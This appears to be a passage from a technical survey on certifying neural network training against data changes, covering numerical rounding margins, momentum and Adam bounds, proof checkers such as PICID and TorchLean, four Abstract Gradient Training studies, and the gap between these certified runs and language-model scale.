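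Alternatively, the certifier can add a margin that covers every order of addition. With 1,000 gradients no larger than 1, the worst-case rule limits the rounding error in their average to 0.00006. Replacing one example can shift that average by 0.002, so the margin is small by comparison. With 60,000 gradients, the margin is 0.0036, about a hundred times the effect of replacing one example. This is a problem for Abstract Gradient Training, which works best with large batches. If the software is guaranteed to add numbers in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, each gradient passes through only 16 additions and the margin falls to 0.000001.

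Data order causes a more ordinary mismatch. The certificate for removing an example assumes that the other examples stay in their batches. But if an operator deletes one line from the data file and reruns the training script with the same seed, the script will usually shuffle the remaining examples differently, and then the certificate doesn't cover the retrained model.

Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales values using the average over the batch, breaks the assumption that examples are processed independently. Changing one example changes the outputs and gradients of all the others in the batch, so a certifier that bounds each example separately would have to include the uncertain batch averages in every bound.

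### Momentum and Adam

Plain gradient descent carries only the parameters from one update to the next. Momentum also carries a velocity v:

v′ = βv + g and θ′ = θ − αv′,

where g is the average gradient and β is often 0.9. A sub-problem therefore has to pass on bounds for v as well as θ, which doubles the number of bounds. Suppose v is 1 at a cut, α is 0.1, and the certifier restarts the next sub-problem with v = 0. Even if all later gradients are zero, the real parameter still moves by 0.1 · (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, and the certificate misses this movement.

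Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter, m of the gradients and s of their squares. Apart from a correction for the first updates, it computes

θ′ = θ − α · m / (√s + η),

where η is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸. Sosnin and colleagues say that their exact method can handle Adam with additional variables. A solver that accepts products can express the quotient q through r² = s and q(r + η) = m, with r ≥ 0. For their interval method, however, Sosnin and colleagues leave out division, because it causes problems when the divisor's interval contains zero.

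Suppose the gradient at the first update is between −0.001 and 0.001. After the correction, m is the gradient and √s is its absolute value, so the quotient is always between −1 and 1. Interval division doesn't use this connection between m and √s, so it divides 0.001 by 10⁻⁸ and allows a quotient of 100,000.

A certifier can limit this error with a separate inequality. For the usual settings, where m keeps 90% of its old value and s keeps 99.9%, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the quotient never exceeds about 7.3 in size. This limit is sound for each step but far too loose for a long run, because with α = 0.001 it lets every parameter move by about 7.3 over 1,000 updates.

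### What a separate checker needs

Certifiers and solvers are large programs, and proving them correct is usually impractical. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* therefore recommends that verifiers produce proofs for a much simpler program to check, so that only the checker needs to be proved correct. For a training certificate, the checker would need the following record of each sub-problem:

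| Record | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|
| Constraints, batch and perturbation model | They match the declared training run |
| Starting box | It contains the box that the previous sub-problem passed on |
| Case splits | Together, the cases cover every possibility |
| Multipliers for each case | They prove the stated bound when recomputed exactly |
| Final bounds | They imply the certified property |

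A certificate from an interval method needs to contain only the boxes. The checker takes each box, recomputes one update with outward rounding, and confirms that the result fits inside the next box. It can check all the updates at the same time, although the certifier had to compute them in order. A certificate from an exact method must contain much more. One *MIBP-Cert* run took 174,552 branches for two updates. At the same rate, ten updates would take about 870,000, and each final case would need its own multipliers.

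Verifiers for trained networks already produce such proofs. PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) writes its proofs in a standard format, and an independent checker confirms them in exact arithmetic. For each case, the proof gives multipliers that combine the network's equations into one that has no solution within the known bounds. PICID can also divide a problem among several workers and join their proofs into one.

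More than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid, but on a benchmark of small controller networks, only six of the parallel version's ten proofs were valid. Two had gaps and two were invalid. On one problem, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, and the gaps in its proof marked the cases where the error could have occurred.

Splitting the work made the proofs slower to check. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the parallel version proved 110 properties instead of 95, but the checker ran out of time or memory on 11 of them. For problems that all the tested methods solved, average checking time rose from 114 to 288 seconds. Isac and colleagues suspect that the workers repeat each other's reasoning because they do not share intermediate results. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that its best method for removing unnecessary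 steps shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average, and checking times by 30% to 88%.

Other work addresses the links between parts. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) attaches a certificate in exact fractions to every step and gives rules for combining the certificates. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part proof: that a simplified network has the desired property, and that the simplified network covers all behaviour of the original. A training certificate has the same structure, with the enclosing set in place of the simplified network.

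None of these tools checks a training run, but TorchLean contains several of the necessary pieces. It is a machine-learning library inside Lean, a programming language whose proof checker accepts only complete proofs. It can check IBP and CROWN bounds operation by operation, and it includes a proof that its backward pass computes the correct gradients in exact arithmetic. It also implements momentum and Adam. The proofs do not cover code for graphics processors, so George and colleagues treat that code's agreement with the mathematical definitions as an assumption to test. TorchLean can instead follow float32 arithmetic bit by bit, but one step in the design of a small controller then took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

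## How large the certified training runs are

The largest training runs with a deterministic certificate all use the interval version of Abstract Gradient Training. They train networks to predict electricity use, make diagnoses from retinal scans, steer a car and classify film reviews. Only the parameters that training changes need bounds, so a network's total size is a poor guide to how much of it a certificate covers. The number of trained parameters and the number of updates are more useful measures, though readers mostly have to work them out from the published settings.

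### Household electricity

The electricity dataset has 2,049,280 examples with 11 features each. The standard network in these experiments has one hidden layer of 50 neurons and one output, so it has 11 · 50 + 50 + 50 + 1 = 651 parameters. Training consists of one pass through the data in batches of 10,000, which takes at most 205 updates. Sosnin and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds per update with certification and 0.12 seconds without, so the certified run takes less than a minute.

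This is the longest of the four runs, but it has by far the fewest parameters. The two million examples add little difficulty because the certifier bounds each one separately and keeps only the resulting parameter box.

Sosnin and colleagues also tested the bounds with an attack on a single target example. In every batch, the attack replaced the features of some other examples with the target's and gave them random labels, to keep the network from learning the target's true label. A second version inserted copies of the target so that the network would learn it faster. In all runs, the loss on the target stayed within the certified range and never came close to either limit. As with the earlier attacks on this network, the gap between the observed losses and the limits could come from loose bounds or weak attacks.

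### Retinal scans

The retinal network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a dense layer of 100 units. Certified training starts from a network that has already learned the other classes and changes only the dense part. The new class has 7,754 images of drusen, which are small deposits under the retina.

The published descriptions do not give the number of trained parameters. In the usual version of this architecture, the convolutional layers pass 3,200 values to the dense layer, which has 3,200 · 100 + 100 = 320,100 parameters, and the output layer adds about a hundred more. The descriptions vary between "the final dense layer" and "the dense layers", so training may have changed only the output weights, but a total of about 320,000 seems more likely.

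Training lasted two epochs with batches of 6,000 images, half of them drusen images. If an epoch is one pass through the drusen images, it takes two or three updates, for a total of four to six. If drusen images make up 30% of each batch instead, the figure given in an appendix, the total is eight to ten. Even if each epoch covered all 97,477 images in the dataset, there would be only 34 updates.

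Retraining was guaranteed to improve accuracy if each batch had fewer than about 600 wrong labels. For the whole dataset, the certificate also covers only about 600 wrong labels, or 8% of the drusen images, because all the wrong labels might fall in the same batch.

The bounds are weaker when the images themselves may change. Sosnin and colleagues report that certified accuracy falls below that of the pre-trained network when about 500 images per batch may change by more than 0.02 in each pixel, even though the pre-training method was chosen to make the network robust to such changes. For backdoor attacks, which also alter the test image, certified accuracy falls below 50% at a change of 0.009 per pixel, even with clean training data. That weakness comes from the finished network or its verification, so a better bound on training would not remove it.

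In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) certified the same kind of network against adding and removing images. When the number of images that could be added or removed was small, well over 90% of the test predictions were stable. Accuracy on the drusen images ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending on how strongly training clipped the gradients.

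### Steering angles

PilotNet predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it on five videos of a drive, then retrained its dense layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting, whose labels might be wrong. The dense layers have 100, 50 and 10 units, plus the output. In the original PilotNet, which has five convolutional layers, they contain about 121,000 parameters. The description of the certified version lists only four, which would pass more values to the dense layers and raise their parameter count to about 390,000.

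The dataset has 31,573 images, so two epochs with batches of 10,000 take at most eight updates, or about seven minutes at 53 seconds per update. Retraining improved the predictions on the new video, but the certified limit on the squared error rose with the number of labels that might be wrong. How fast it rose depended strongly on how much each label could change. One set of certified steering angles allows 300 labels per batch to change by up to 0.01.

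Both image runs were effectively shorter than they look from the number of updates, because the learning rate falls steeply. The rate is α / (1 + ηk), with η = 5 for the retinal scans and η = 10 for PilotNet. If k counts updates from zero, the first update accounts for 71% of the combined step size in a retinal run of six updates and 80% in a PilotNet run of eight. The first update is also the easiest to bound, because it starts from known parameters.

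### Film reviews

The fourth study classifies 40,000 film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2 converts each review into 768 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units learns from those. That network has 768 · 100 + 100 + 100 + 1 = 77,001 parameters. Sosnin and colleagues list three epochs and a batch size of 100,000 for this task. The batch size is larger than the number of reviews, so each epoch was presumably a single update on the full dataset.

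GPT-2's own weights never change, although Wicker and colleagues describe the task as fine-tuning GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2, which produces vectors of this length, has about 124 million parameters, so the certified part is less than 0.1% of the combined model. The network was nearly 80% accurate, and some test predictions were stable even if up to 50 reviews were added or removed. A certified run took about 55 seconds, compared with 25 for ordinary training.

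Freezing the two convolutional layers in the retinal network helps mainly because uncertain weights then appear in only two layers instead of four, and the backward pass stops before it reaches the convolutions. The reduction in parameters matters less, since these layers contain only about 8,500, far fewer than the dense part. In the film review task, freezing GPT-2 lets the certifier avoid all of that model's layers in the same way.

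### What tightens and loosens the bounds

Sosnin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the electricity data, with up to 100 examples per batch changing by 0.01 in each feature. Larger batches gave tighter bounds. The changed examples make up 1% of each average gradient with batches of 10,000, but 10% with batches of 1,000, which also take ten times as many updates per pass through the data. At the same learning rate, the total direct effect of the changes over the run is therefore 100 times as large with the smaller batches. The actual difference can be larger, because each update also widens the box left by the previous one.

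The one-parameter model from earlier shows why a higher learning rate sped up both the learning and the loosening of the bounds. Its box grows by a factor of 1 + α at every update:

| Learning rate | Updates | Distance to the optimum covered | Growth of an existing box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 205 | 64% | 2.8 times |
| 0.02 | 205 | 98% | 58 times |
| 0.005 | 820 | 98% | 60 times |

For the same number of updates, the lower rate gives a much tighter box, but mainly because the model has learned less. Once the model has learned as much as it does at the higher rate, the box is no tighter.

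Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds, as expected from the way interval errors add up across neurons and layers.

Training for more epochs also weakens the guarantees. Wicker and colleagues observed this on the film reviews and suggest stopping early. Before the first update, no change to the data can alter a prediction, because all runs start from the same parameters, but the classifier is no better than chance. Certified stability therefore means little unless the accuracy is reported with it.

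Stronger clipping has a similar trade-off. In the retinal experiments by Wicker and colleagues, a lower clipping limit certified more predictions and reduced accuracy.

The slowdown from certification varies more than the usual summary of "less than twice the time of standard training" implies. Sosnin and colleagues found that each update took 1.3 times as long as in ordinary training for PilotNet, 1.5 times for the MNIST digits, 2.1 times for electricity and 9.6 times for the retinal scans. The last figure is probably so high because the certifier needs bounds for each example, while ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients. With 6,000 images and 320,000 parameters, one set of bounds contains 1.9 billion numbers. PilotNet also has many trained parameters, but its ordinary training already takes 42 seconds per update, so the extra work increases the time by a smaller factor.

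### The approaches side by side

The table lists the main results for each approach. AGT stands for the interval version of Abstract Gradient Training, and "all four" means the method splits the problem by iteration, layer, parameter and training example.

| Method and task | Split | Parameters certified | Updates | Allowed changes | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method, half-moons | Parameter | 10 | 14 | 1 flipped label | Box of total width 15.3 | 54 minutes |
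| Windows of five updates, half-moons | Iteration, parameter | 10 | 14 | 1 flipped label | Box of total width 52.2 | 15 hours |
| MIBP-Cert, Two-Moons | Iteration, parameter | 102 | About 5–10 | All features, by up to 0.01 | 81.4% certified accuracy | 19 s per update, measured at 0.0001 |
| FullCert, Two-Moons | All four | Under 200 | Up to 1,000 | All features, by up to 0.01 | 71.5% certified accuracy | 0.014 s per update |
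| AGT, electricity | All four | 651 | Up to 205 | Small changes to up to 10,000 examples per batch | Useful limit on the squared error | Under 1 minute |
| AGT, MNIST | All four | 330 | 3 | Flipped labels | Lower certified accuracy than the ensemble | About 5 s |
| AGT, retinal scans | All four | Probably 320,000 | Probably 4–10 | About 600 wrong labels per batch | Accuracy no worse than before retraining | About 1 s per update |
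| AGT, PilotNet | All four | 121,000–390,000 | Up to 8 | 300 labels per batch, by up to 0.01 | Limits on steering angles | 53 s per update |
| AGT, film reviews | All four | 77,001 | Probably 3 | Up to 50 reviews added or removed | Some predictions stable | 55 s |
| Partition ensemble, MNIST | Training example | None; 3,000 models vote | Any number | Flipped labels | Higher certified accuracy than AGT | About 20 hours |
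| Private training, VaultGemma | Iteration | 1 billion | 100,000 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,048 TPU chips; hours not given |

Only a few of these rows can be compared directly. The exact method and the windows bound the same training run, so the difference in their widths shows how much the cuts loosen the bounds. *MIBP-Cert* and *FullCert* use the same task and perturbation model but different numbers of training examples and updates. The two MNIST rows use the same kind of attack on different models.

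The results in the other rows measure different things. A box width depends on the scale of the parameters and does not show how many predictions are certified. A stable prediction may be wrong, while certified accuracy counts only correct ones. There is also no simple way to compare the size of a budget that lets 600 labels change completely with a change of 0.01 to every feature.

VaultGemma's billion parameters are the least comparable figure, because its guarantee concerns probabilities and does not bound the released model's parameters. The ensemble certificate is deterministic but covers only the ensemble's vote. The sampled barrier certificates reached 11 million parameters, but they are not in the table because they are also probabilistic.

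### Certifying adapters and transformers

No one appears to have published a deterministic certificate for training the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The same is true of adapters such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which train small added matrices and leave the model's own weights frozen. The closest work certifies small classifiers on top of frozen language models, as in the film review study.

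The number of parameters in an adapter would not be the main obstacle. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with rank 8 trains two smaller matrices with 65,536 parameters in total. Adapting two such weight matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million parameters, 13 times as many as in the retinal study.

The position of these parameters makes the problem harder. The gradient for an adapter in the first layer passes through all the layers above it, whose inputs are uncertain because they depend on other adapters. In the earlier example with 100 neurons per layer, intervals became ten times wider with each layer, so over 32 layers they would become 10³² times wider. Transformers also contain softmax and normalization steps that divide by uncertain quantities, and the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues does not cover division. LoRA also multiplies its two trained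 matrices together, so both factors are uncertain. Placing a single adapter just before the output would avoid most of these layers, but the task would then be close to training a small classifier on fixed features.

A 2026 method makes longer runs possible by changing the guarantee. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* divides training into windows and proceeds as follows:

1. It uses Abstract Gradient Training to compute parameter boxes for one window, for several budgets.
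2. It uses the boxes to limit how far one changed example can move the parameters.
3. It adds random noise in proportion to that limit.
4. It starts the next window from the noisy parameters, with a box of width zero.

The last step is valid because the noise already protects the data used earlier, and the total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from each window. The boxes therefore don't have to grow over the whole run. In tests on MNIST and the film reviews, the method did better than DP-SGD for small ε when both used the same batch size and learning rate. According to the paper, the method covers fewer kinds of models than other private learning methods.

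Its noise rule also favours small models. For pure differential privacy (δ = 0), the noise has to cover the largest value of

e^(−βk) · Aₖ, with β ≤ ε / (6p),

where p is the number of parameters and Aₖ limits the effect of one more change after k examples have already changed. The exponential factor is supposed to make unlikely cases with many changes matter less. But for a network with 77,001 parameters and ε = 1, it is still 0.92 when all 40,000 reviews have changed. The noise then has to be almost as large as if the whole dataset were in doubt. Aₖ also adds up the possible movement of all the parameters, and every parameter receives noise scaled to that total.

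### How far this is from a language model

Language models now range from about a billion parameters to more than a trillion. The retinal study had an estimated 320,000 trained parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than the lower end of that range and three million times fewer than the upper end. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 updates, nearly 500 times as many as the electricity run, the longest run in the four AGT studies.

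No single certified run comes close to VaultGemma in both the number of parameters and the number of updates. Multiplying the two gives about 130,000 for the electricity run and 1.9 million for a retinal run of six updates. For VaultGemma the product is 10¹⁴, about 50 million times that of the retinal run.

More computing power would help certify models with more parameters, since interval arithmetic takes only a few times as long as ordinary training. Memory is a more serious limit. To apply a budget of 600 changed examples, a simple implementation keeps the 600 largest possible increases and the 600 largest possible decreases for every parameter. For a billion parameters, that is 1.2 trillion numbers, or 4.8 terabytes at four bytes each. A certifier can use less memory by going through each batch several times.

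The number of updates is harder to deal with. If each update makes the boxes 1% wider, they grow by a factor of 7.7 over 205 updates and by a factor of about 10⁴³² over 100,000. Even growth of 0.01% per update would make them 22,000 times wider over a run as long as VaultGemma's. Large batches would offset some of this, since 600 changed sequences are only about 0.1% of VaultGemma's batches, compared with 10% of a batch in the retinal study. But smaller changes only make the boxes narrower at first, and existing uncertainty about the parameters would still grow with every update.
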